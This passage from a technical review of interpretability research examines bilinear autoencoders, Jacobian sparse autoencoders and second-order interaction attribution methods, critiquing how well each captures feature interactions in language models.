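For a stream of 1,024 dimensions this table has over a million entries, but training never has to write it out. If x has length 1, the squared error is

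Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼfₖ (lⱼ·lₖ)(rⱼ·rₖ) − 2 Σⱼ fⱼ² + 1

The double sum is the squared size of the reconstruction, and the final 1 is the squared size of the target. The middle term measures their overlap, and it is simple because the overlap between xxᵀ and lⱼrⱼᵀ is fⱼ. The whole formula can be computed from dot products of vectors.

A penalty, rather than a TopK rule, encourages each feature to concentrate its activity on a few tokens, without pushing its overall scale towards zero. On a density scale from 0 (active on a single token) to 1 (equally active on all tokens), Dooms and Gauderis reduced the average from 0.6 to 0.2 in Qwen3-0.6B without increasing the reconstruction error. Most feature strengths are then tiny, but few are exactly zero.

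### The shapes that quadratic features find

Bilinear autoencoders are mainly meant to find concepts that don't lie along a single direction. Some concepts seem to occupy a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. A combination of quadratic features is also a quadratic function of x, and its eigenvectors show which directions it uses. For example, (e₁·x)² + (e₂·x)² is constant on any circle around the origin in the plane of e₁ and e₂. One such function can describe a concept whose examples lie on a circle, whereas an ordinary SAE would need several features for different parts of the circle.

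Dooms and Gauderis looked for groups of quadratic features that work together in the reconstruction, took the three most important eigenvectors of each group, and plotted activations along them. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle. The plots are linear projections, so these shapes must be present in the activations. They inspected about 50 groups and published the most interesting ones. They estimate that roughly half had some structure beyond straight lines.

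In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the same two researchers and two colleagues compared three kinds of quadratic feature on a version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters:

- **Atomic:** the square of a single projection, (w·x)².
- **Composite:** a weighted sum of a few such squares, about 16 on average, from a pool that all features share.
- **Quadratic:** a weighted sum with no limit on the number of squares.

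In every layer tested, the quadratic features had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic ones the highest. The composite features are probably the most useful in practice. Five dimensions captured most of them well, while the unrestricted features used so many dimensions that plots show little of their structure.

The composite features included one that placed "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another was positive or negative for the word "in" depending on whether a time or a place came next. However, about a tenth of the features were active on a large share of tokens and showed nothing of interest.

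The comparison with ordinary SAEs is harder to interpret. An SAE reconstructs x, not xxᵀ, so its error must be converted. If x and x̂ both have length 1 and the squared error is s, the squared error for the table of products is 2s − s²/2, or about twice as large. After this conversion, bilinear autoencoders did better than a TopK SAE in most layers. But the SAE could use only 32 features per token, whereas a bilinear autoencoder can combine small contributions from thousands. The SAE was also trained to minimize the error in x, not the error in the products. The result therefore shows that quadratic features can reconstruct products well, but it doesn't show that they describe the activation more briefly or accurately.

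Individual features also varied between training runs. When only the sparsity penalty differed, single features agreed by 15% to 50%, while whole autoencoders with similar sparsity agreed by over 90%. The overall space seems to be a stable property of the activations, but its division into features is not, so there is reason to be cautious about treating any one quadratic feature as a unit of the network.

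### Products of activations and products of features

PolySAE's products have identifiable parts, so an analyst can look up what "star" and "coffee" respond to and then examine what their product adds. A quadratic feature doesn't generally have such parts because, like a bilinear neuron, it can mix the products of many pairs of underlying features. Dooms and Gauderis show the first few features of one autoencoder as an unselected sample. One responds most strongly to a comma followed by "and", and more weakly to either alone. Another responds both to words like "global" and to words like "believe", probably only because the two groups share some directions.

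*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* describes quadratic features as detecting patterns of co-occurrence, which seems right. A large product shows that two projections of the activation x are large together, but not whether the network uses the combination or which of the two came first. As in a bilinear layer, the features can distinguish "house dog" from "dog house" only if x already encodes each word's role.

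Quadratic features also discard the overall sign of the activation, since x and −x have the same table of products, xxᵀ. This makes interventions harder than with PolySAE. Even a perfect reconstruction of xxᵀ leaves two candidates for x, and an imperfect one usually isn't the product table of any single vector. A researcher therefore can't put the reconstruction directly back into the model to test whether the model still works. Both papers leave causal tests to future work.

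## Training dictionaries for a sparse Jacobian

Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) address what a layer computes rather than how an activation is composed. Unlike the weight-based analysis of bilinear layers, they work on an ordinary MLP. Training one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output does nothing to encourage simple connections between the two, so each output feature can depend a little on a great many input features. Farnik and colleagues compare this to a Python function with 32,000 arguments, which would be nearly impossible to reason about even if every argument had a clear name. JSAEs add a training penalty that favours dictionaries in which each output feature depends on few input features.

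### Two dictionaries around one MLP

Let s be the strengths of the input features and t the strengths of the output features. The function from one to the other decodes s into an activation, passes it through the MLP and encodes the result:

t = F(s) = encode_out(MLP(decode_in(s)))

J_ij is the entry of F's Jacobian for output feature i and input feature j. Both dictionaries are TopK SAEs, and they train together on the loss

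error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |J_ij|

The first two terms are the squared errors in reconstructing the MLP's input x and output y. The third is an L1 penalty on the Jacobian, weighted by λ. Setting λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs. Training doesn't change the MLP's weights, so the penalty affects only which features the dictionaries learn.

The full Jacobian would be far too large to compute directly. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion entries. But only k features are active on each side for any one token. An inactive output feature has a derivative of zero because the TopK rule holds it at zero. Slightly increasing an inactive input feature, however, would usually affect the MLP, so Farnik and colleagues apply the TopK rule to s a second time at the start of F. This leaves s unchanged but sets the derivatives for inactive inputs to zero.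 Only k × k entries remain per token, or 1,024 when k is 32, about a millionth of the original number.

They also derived a formula for these entries, which is much faster than general-purpose differentiation:

J_active = E W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁ D

D contains the decoder directions of the active input features, and E contains the encoder directions of the active output features. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, z is the vector of inputs to its neurons, and φ′ is the slope of its nonlinearity. Each entry is therefore a sum over neurons. For a given pair of features, only the slopes φ′(z) change from one input to another.

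Training a pair of JSAEs on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 9% to the training time.

### Sparser connections at a small cost

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The penalty doesn't make Jacobian entries exactly zero, so they counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. JSAEs had far fewer entries above these thresholds than ordinary SAEs.

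A penalty could reduce this count just by shrinking every entry. However, norms that depend mostly on the Jacobian's few largest entries stayed roughly constant while the L1 and L2 norms fell. The Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was an increase in sparsity.

For layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the best trade-off was at about λ = 0.5. At that value, replacing the real activations with the JSAEs' reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than using ordinary SAEs' reconstructions did, and the Jacobian was much sparser. For Pythia-70m, the best value was about 1. Larger penalties made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

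They also published examples for five of the 32 most strongly connected feature pairs in Pythia-410m, with Jacobian entries of up to 0.4. In each pair, the two features respond to much the same text, such as "didn" and "couldn" before "'t", the prefix "non-", or passages about food service. These connections seem mainly to carry a concept through the layer. None of the five shows a few different concepts combining into a new one, the case where a sparse description of the computation would be most useful.

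### Why the random-network control matters

JSAE features scored about as well as ordinary SAE features on automated interpretability tests. In these tests, a language model explains a feature, and a language model then uses the explanation to judge which highlighted tokens activate it. However, good scores do not show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance when each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, which shows that the tests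 could still detect meaningless features.

A random network still passes on information about its input, and text already has a sparse structure. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to just one or a few tokens. In trained networks, but not random ones, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, a difference that didn't show up in the standard scores.

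Farnik and colleagues therefore trained dictionaries on a randomly re-initialised copy of Pythia-410m. The Jacobian was sparser for the trained network than for the random one with both ordinary SAEs and JSAEs, and the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained network. This suggests that JSAEs find structure that the network learned, which the interpretability scores alone could not show.

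The comparison has a weakness, though, because it again counts entries above fixed thresholds. If training only halved the MLP's output, the output features would be half as strong and every entry half as large. Fewer entries would pass the thresholds, even though the pattern of connections would be unchanged. The check with different norms addresses this problem for the penalty, but not for the comparison between trained and random networks. Repeating the check for that comparison would make the result more convincing.

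Scale was also a problem when Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in Gemma. In many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features dominated the comparison until the researchers left out the scaling that the model applies after the MLP.

### An independent test

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested whether a model still works when most connections between two dictionaries are cut. They ranked the connections by importance, kept only the top n and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They repeated this for many values of n and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. Lower scores are better because they mean the model needs fewer connections.

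Fillingham and colleagues' model had only four layers and 216,000 parameters, and they trained it on Shakespeare's text one character at a time. For each layer, they chose the λ that gave JSAEs the best score, but JSAEs still beat ordinary TopK SAEs in only two of the four layers. They report an overall improvement of 8.5%, but the scores they list for each layer add up to only about 1%.

This score also penalises poor reconstruction, because it compares predictions with those of the original model. A second version instead compares them with the predictions of a model that uses the dictionaries' reconstructions but keeps every connection. The table shows the best result for each layer and version, so λ can differ between the two columns.

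| Layer | JSAE score compared with TopK, including reconstruction | JSAE score compared with TopK, connections only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 602% worse | 77% better |
| Second | 25% better | 81% better |
| Third | 10% better | 91% better |
| Fourth | 14% worse | 46% worse |

The first layer's scores are very small, so the 602% has little effect on the total. The penalty makes connections sparser in three of the layers, but worse reconstruction cancels much of the benefit. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer may not suit this kind of penalty, or that they did not try the right values of λ. It is also unclear how well results from such a small model apply to larger ones.

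### Gated MLPs, attention and several layers

The original JSAEs cover a single MLP of the older, ungated type. Fillingham and colleagues extended the formula to include the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP. Layer normalisation was an obstacle, because each of its outputs depends on every entry of its input, which makes the Jacobian too expensive to compute throughout training. They replaced it with a function that acts on each entry separately. The new formula is

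J_active = E (I + W₂ diag(φ′(z)) W₁ H) D

where I represents the bypass and H is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the replacement function. Using it on an existing model means fine-tuning that model first, so the analysis no longer describes exactly the original.

Attention is much harder, because the output at one token depends on all earlier tokens. For 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian of an attention layer has about 600 billion entries and would need 2.25 terabytes of memory.

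For whole transformer blocks, Fillingham and colleagues instead propose Staircase SAEs, which have no Jacobian penalty. Each layer's dictionary contains the features of all earlier layers plus some new ones, so a feature that passes through unchanged doesn't need a new copy at each layer. They report a 63% improvement over TopK SAEs in relative score, which is the area divided by the number of possible connections. But the area itself was 29% worse, and the relative score improved only because Staircase SAEs have many more possible connections. In the last block, the area more than doubled, but the relative score improved by 89% because there were 20 times as many possible connections. The improvement in relative score is therefore weak evidence that the connections became easier to understand.

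Farnik and colleagues expected gated MLPs to be fairly easy to include. With g = W_g x and u = W_u x, the Jacobian of a gated MLP is

W_down [diag(φ′(g) ⊙ u) W_g + diag(φ(g)) W_u]

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated this Jacobian for Gemma to evaluate transcoders, not to train dictionaries. No one appears to have published JSAEs for gated MLPs or attention. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) still describes JSAEs as a method for one MLP layer.

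Noroozi and colleagues use a Jacobian to select the directions an SAE is trained on, but not to connect individual features. They average the Jacobian from one layer of Gemma 2 2B to the last, and train the SAE on the 1,536 of 2,304 directions with the greatest average effect on the last layer.

### What the linearity test can miss

Because the Jacobian describes only small changes, an input feature could have an entry near zero and still have a large effect when it switched off. To test for this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the strength of one input feature (the median strength was 2.5) and kept the other inputs fixed. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs of input and output features, the size of the change in the output feature nearly matched the Jacobian entry.

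Most of the exceptions had entries near zero but large changes in the output. In these cases, the output feature was close to the point where it switches off, and the intervention pushed it past that point.

In a second test, Farnik and colleagues plotted the output feature's strength against the input feature's strength across a range of values. Of 10,000 such functions, 88% were straight lines, 10% were zero up to a threshold and straight above it, and 2% had some other shape. They conclude that F is approximately linear, so the Jacobian is a good guide to which output features depend on which input features.

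This is reasonable evidence about the effect of one feature at a time, though the 97.7% is a little less impressive than it sounds because most entries are close to zero and a feature with almost no effect passes easily. But neither test can rule out interactions. Suppose an output is the product s₁ × s₂, which is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3, its Jacobian is (3, 2), the same as for the linear function 3s₁ + 2s₂ − 6.

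| Inputs | s₁ × s₂ | 3s₁ + 2s₂ − 6 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The two functions agree when either input alone falls by 1 and differ only when both do, so the product would pass the one-at-a-time test perfectly. Farnik and colleagues also found very small second derivatives, but these too concerned one input at a time, and the second derivative of s₁ × s₂ with respect to s₁ is zero.

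This problem can easily arise in practice. In the bilinear negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found, negation features interact with negative sentiment but barely with themselves. Each feature's effect would be nearly linear if the other were held fixed, even though the circuit works by combining them.

### Comparing entries across inputs

The Jacobian can reveal the product if one looks at more than one input. At (2, 0), the derivatives of s₁ × s₂ are (0, 2), so the first entry has fallen from 3 to 0 because the second feature is off. For the linear function, the entries are (3, 2) everywhere. (A JSAE would actually record (0, 0) at this point, because its second TopK step sets the derivative for the inactive feature s₂ to zero.)

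If F were linear in all its inputs together, the Jacobian entry for a given pair of features would be the same whenever both were active. Farnik and colleagues published statistics on how much these entries vary but didn't use them to test for interactions.

| Model | Median size of a pair's entry | Median standard deviation of a pair's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
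| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 |

The typical standard deviation of a Jacobian entry is 25% to 38% of the typical entry's size. Most of the one-feature functions are straight lines, so changes in the input feature's own strength probably explain little of this variation. Much of it must then come from the rest of the activation, which suggests that interactions are fairly common. They don't seem to dominate, since the entries vary by less than their typical size.

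These figures are only a rough guide. Half of the pairs occurred no more than two to six times, depending on the model, so many of the standard deviations are based on very few observations. The statistics also don't show which other features caused the variation.

A direct test would be to switch off a third feature m and recalculate an entry J_ij with everything else fixed. If the entry changes, the effect of j on i depends on m. Repeating this for many combinations of i, j and m would show how common interactions are and which features take part. Mixed second differences, which compare the effect of changing two features together with the effects of changing each alone, give the same information.

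### What a connection says about the computation

From large Jacobian entries for "dog" and "bite", an analyst would know that a rabies feature depends on both in the current context, but not whether the layer adds their effects or responds only to the combination.

Other ways of scoring connections have the same limitation. Fillingham and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the derivative with respect to each input along a straight path from zero to the actual strengths, then multiply that average by the input's strength. When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3, both inputs score 3 for the product s₁ × s₂ and also for the sum 1.5s₁ + s₂.

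A connection also doesn't represent roles, such as who bit whom. If the features don't mark roles, the same features at the same strengths give the same Jacobian whoever did the biting. A connection could start from a feature for "dog as biter", but then the feature would represent the role, rather than the connection.

JSAEs could still make interactions easier to find. With 32 active inputs, 496 pairs might jointly affect an output feature. If only five inputs have large Jacobian entries, there are 10 pairs among them. An analyst would have to collect those five from many contexts, because when an output depends on the product of two inputs, the entry for one is zero whenever the other is off.

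## Second-order attribution between internal features

A Jacobian entry is a first-order attribution, a single number for the effect of one input on one output. Such scores can mislead when the effect of one input depends on another. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Standard methods score both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from the combination. Second-order attribution gives the pair its own score. Researchers first applied most of these methods to words, pixels or table columns, and have only recently applied them to attention heads and SAE features.

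### The mixed difference

Let f(i, j) be a network's output when features i and j are both present, f(i) and f(j) the output when only one is, and f(none) the output when neither is. The mixed difference is

f(i, j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(none)

This is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus the effect of adding i when j is absent.

| Rule | f(none) | f(i) | f(j) | f(i, j) | Mixed difference |
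|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Researchers usually call a positive value synergy and a negative one redundancy, though XOR also gives a negative value, and its two features cancel rather than duplicate each other.

The interaction between two features can depend on which other features are present. For example, in the neuron ReLU(d + b + m − 1), "dog" and "bite" interact only if "man" is absent. To give a pair a single score, a method has to average over such contexts.

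### Averaging over contexts

The standard averages come from game theory, which treats the features as players and the output as their joint payoff. Suppose there are n players. Let T be a set of players other than i and j, let t be its size, and let δ(T) be the mixed difference of i and j when the players in T are present. The Shapley interaction index is

Σ_T [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] δ(T)

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) propose a different weighting. For pairs, with C(n − 1, t) as the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1, it is

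(2/n) Σ_T δ(T) / C(n − 1, t)

The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small contexts. The Banzhaf interaction index, which *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares with both, weights every individual context equally.

The choice matters even for a majority vote among three players. If the third player is absent, the other two form an AND, with a mixed difference of 1. If the third is present, they form an OR, with a mixed difference of −1. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair and the Shapley–Taylor index is 1/3, and neither value shows that the sign of the interaction depends on the third player.

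Shapley–Taylor has the advantage that its scores add up to f(all) − f(none). Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 0 or 1. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair c/3, for a total of c. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c, even though the actual interaction is only c.

Pair scores of any kind poorly describe a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three features are on. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when random values replace the absent features, some indices give every pair a score of zero and others give every pair a score of magnitude 1/4. No pair has any effect without the third feature. Shapley–Taylor can give the triple its own score, but a table of pairs would omit it.

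Aghilar and colleagues prefer to record the extremes across contexts. They define a pair's synergy as its largest positive mixed difference, and its redundancy as the size of its most negative one. In the majority vote both are 1, which shows that the interaction changes sign between contexts.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients, the method behind Fillingham and colleagues' connection scores, cannot distinguish s₁ × s₂ from 1.5s₁ + s₂ at s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, solve this by applying the method twice. The first application gives input i a score, which is itself a function of all the inputs. The second measures how much input j contributes to that score. For two different inputs, the result is

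Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ) dα dβ

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, α and β run from 0 to 1, and the second derivative is evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′).

| Function | Input 1 alone | The pair (Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁) | Input 2 alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5s₁ + s₂ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| s₁ × s₂ | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |

Integrated Hessians separates the two functions, but it attributes only half of the product to the pair, while the mixed difference and Shapley–Taylor attribute all of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Shapley–Taylor as a sampling approximation of Integrated Hessians, which can't be quite right, since they give different results for a plain product.

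Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". A transformer classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

Networks with ReLU neurons need extra care. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The neuron ReLU(d + b − 1) computes an AND and has a mixed difference of 1, yet its Hessian (the table of second derivatives) is zero on both sides of the corner. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU in the trained network with the smooth function SoftPlus:

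(1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

Here β is a separate constant that sets how sharp the corner is. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead averages the network's output over small random changes to the input, and the size of those changes sets the scale of the interactions it measures. In a synthetic test where the interactions varied with distance from one point, SmoothHess found them and the SoftPlus version did not.

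Most current language models use smooth activation functions, but SAE encoders with ReLU or TopK reintroduce points where the function is not differentiable. Mixed differences avoid this problem because they use finite changes instead of derivatives.

### Similarity between two inputs

BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, explains why a network treats two inputs as similar. The network turns each input into a vector, and the similarity is the dot product φ(x)·φ(x′). For each entry m of the vector, a first-order method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward through the layers and divides the entry among the input features. BiLRP multiplies the results:

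Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢₘ(x) Rⱼₘ(x′)

In a ReLU network without biases, these scores add up exactly to the similarity. The zero Hessian doesn't prevent the method from finding interactions, because i and j belong to separate inputs and the dot product multiplies terms from one by terms from the other. The method needs two LRP calculations per entry of φ, regardless of the number of feature pairs.

Unlike the other indices, BiLRP scores ordered pairs, so "dog" in the first text paired with "man" in the second has a different score from "man" in the first paired with "dog" in the second. The order records only which text each word came from, not who did what to whom within either text. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders.

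### Too many combinations

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, while the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, reaching about 4.3 billion at 32 features. Janizek and colleagues would have needed about 1,000 hours to get even a rough estimate of the Shapley interaction index for a small network with 500 inputs. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction indices at about 20 features, compared with about 1,000 for SPEX.

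SPEX rewrites the output as a sum over sets of features:

f(S) = Σ_K (−1)^|S∩K| F(K)

F(K) is large if the output depends on whether an odd or even number of the features in K are present. For a pair, it equals one quarter of the average mixed difference. SPEX assumes that nearly all F(K) are close to zero. It runs the model on groups of masked inputs, chosen so that the coefficients fall into a small number of bins and many bins contain only one large coefficient. Changing the masks in known ways flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies K. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code.

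Finding interactions among up to five of 100 features takes about 20,000 runs of the model, though there are over 75 million sets of exactly five. In experiments on long texts, SPEX predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by roughly another factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important interactions tend to contain smaller important ones. Dropping a feature from an important set leaves another important set more than 80% of the time on average. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs on random masks and reads the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy. The method does worse when large interactions have no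 important subsets, as in a three-way XOR.

Accurate prediction shows that the interactions help describe the output, but not that each one means what it seems to. Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences people marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations are a flat set, so they can confirm which items matter but not how the items combine.

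### Attention heads as players

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time. They set the outputs of some heads to zero and measured accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. At every pruning level they report, ProxySPEX selected better heads to keep than a model without interactions did. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the variation in the last three layers than in earlier ones.

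Some of this interaction may come from using accuracy as the output. Suppose two heads each add a fixed amount to the correct answer's score, and the model outputs that answer only when both amounts are present. The heads' effects on the score are additive, but their combined effect on accuracy is a logical AND.

Aghilar and colleagues studied ten heads in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had assigned roles to the heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect that "John" appears twice, S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John", and name movers copy "Mary". Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 subsets of the ten heads, replacing the output of each removed head with its mean.

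| Heads | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The first and last rows fit the known circuit, in which S-inhibition needs information from earlier heads and two ways of detecting a repeated name can replace each other. The caption to these results describes pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but the numbers show more synergy than redundancy for both kinds of pair. Each pair's score is a maximum over 256 contexts, so one unusual context can determine it.

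Other studies remove heads from the intact model, which makes the signs easy to misread. The table shows how much the output falls.

| Rule | Remove i | Remove j | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If two components back each other up, removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found this pattern in the same name task. Removing the three main name movers changed the model's preference for the correct name by 0.28, and removing their backups as well changed it by 1.30. The eleven heads' individual effects add up to only 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the effects were approximately additive.

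Two other papers found the opposite pattern and seem to draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed features three at a time from a model of biological cells. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper infers that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once, but an AND gate would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) concludes that six heads involved in sycophancy compensate for one another, because removing them together had only about 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their individual effects. Six links in a chain would give one sixth, or about 0.17. Both results could also occur if the measure of damage levels off.

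Averages can hide interactions between heads too. In an image classifier, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found that paths through two heads had a small net effect because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. The paper does not interpret these interactions.

### SAE features as players

The most thorough experiment on dictionary features is by Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token, and measured an output such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They kept the rest of the activation fixed, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For each prompt, they fitted an additive model and a model with terms for all 120 pairs to the results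 for 256 subsets, then tested both on 128 other subsets.

The experiments covered six behaviours in each of three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The additive model typically left 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation unexplained, depending on the setting. Adding pairwise terms explained well over half of the remainder in most settings and raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

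The effects of these features were close to additive, partly because the main experiments intervened at fairly late layers, which left fewer subsequent layers where features could interact. At the earliest layers tested, the additive model left 11% to 28% unexplained for three of the behaviours.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether SAE features interact less than arbitrary directions. They replaced the 16 feature vectors with random mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum. The additive model did worse with the mixtures in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, it left 12.0% unexplained with the mixtures and 2.2% with SAE features. The difference was negligible in a few settings, such as comparing numbers in the same model, where the shares were 6.6% and 6.5%. SAE features therefore tend to interact less, even though SAE training does not reward this.

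Interactions were much stronger when the researchers added features to steer a model. They used 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 difficult questions. An additive model left 64% of the variation between combinations unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%. Using accuracy as the output may again contribute to the interactions, but the individual effects of these steering directions don't reliably predict their combined effect.

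This evidence is still limited. Ma and colleagues measure how much feature pairs matter overall, but they don't identify an important pair and show what it computes. Pearce and colleagues did this for negation in a bilinear layer, but no one appears to have published a comparable experiment on transcoder features.

Derivatives might reduce the compute needed to find individual pairs. Attribution patching uses only the gradient to estimate the effect of changing a component's activation by δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian for that component. In Llama-3.1-8B, repeating the correction in several steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Most of the curvature came from the rest of the network, not from the component's own nonlinearity.

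This term corrects the estimate for one component. The interaction between components i and j is approximately δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ. Zhang and Wang leave this interaction out because they count about n² calculations for n components. In principle, n Hessian-vector products should be enough, since each one can give a component's interactions with all the others.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Every method above compares a feature's presence with its absence, and the analyst has to choose what absence means. For the product s₁ × s₂ and baselines b₁ and b₂, the mixed difference is

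(s₁ − b₁)(s₂ − b₂)

For the product s₁s₂, the interaction term is (s₁ − b₁)(s₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the baselines. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3, it is 6 when both baselines are 0, 2 when both are 1, and −2 when b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1. The same product can therefore look like synergy (a positive term) or redundancy (a negative one), depending on the baselines.

One response is to average over many baselines, as Janizek and colleagues do with examples from the training data. Aghilar and colleagues argue that no baseline is uniquely correct, because each one defines a different question. They recommend reporting how much the results change with the baseline. In their synthetic tests, the ranking of features was stable across two choices of baseline.

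Removing features may also create activations the model would never produce on real text, so the measured interactions might reflect how the model responds to unrealistic activations. Ma and colleagues limit this by keeping the rest of the activation fixed, so that the model behaves normally when no features are removed. When they halved the features' strengths instead of setting them to zero, the additive model left less unexplained in eight of nine settings. This is reassuring about small changes, but it doesn't rule out the problem, because any smooth function looks more linear over a shorter distance.

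### Pair scores and roles

Swapping i and j doesn't change the mixed difference. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an animal bites a human and 0 otherwise, and removing either noun makes the output 0. The pair then has the following scores:

| Players | "The dog bit the man" | "The man bit the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Features without positions | {dog, man}: 1 | {dog, man}: 0 |
| Features at word positions | {dog at 2, man at 5}: 1 | {man at 2, dog at 5}: 0 |

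In the first row, both sentences have the same label. An analyst given just the score of 1 could not distinguish this network from one that only checks whether a dog and a man are both mentioned. Comparing the original sentence with the swapped one would reveal the difference, but the index does not include that comparison.

With positions, the two arrangements have different labels, so one table can include both. But position doesn't determine role, since the pair {man at 2, dog at 7} also scores 1 in the passive "the man was bitten by the dog". Features such as "dog as biter" would encode the roles, but the binding would then already be in the dictionary, as with PolySAE and JSAEs.

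Experiments like Ma and colleagues' are also complicated by having all the players at one token. The score for "dog" and "man" could differ between the two sentences even if neither feature marks a role, because the fixed remainder of the activation could contain the role information.

Images raise the same problem. Kang and colleagues analyzed a model that described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball. The patches showing the dog and the ball had a positive interaction, which they take as a sign that the model understands the dog is playing with the ball. But the description mentions both objects, so the model might need both patches to produce it even if it didn't infer their relationship from the image.

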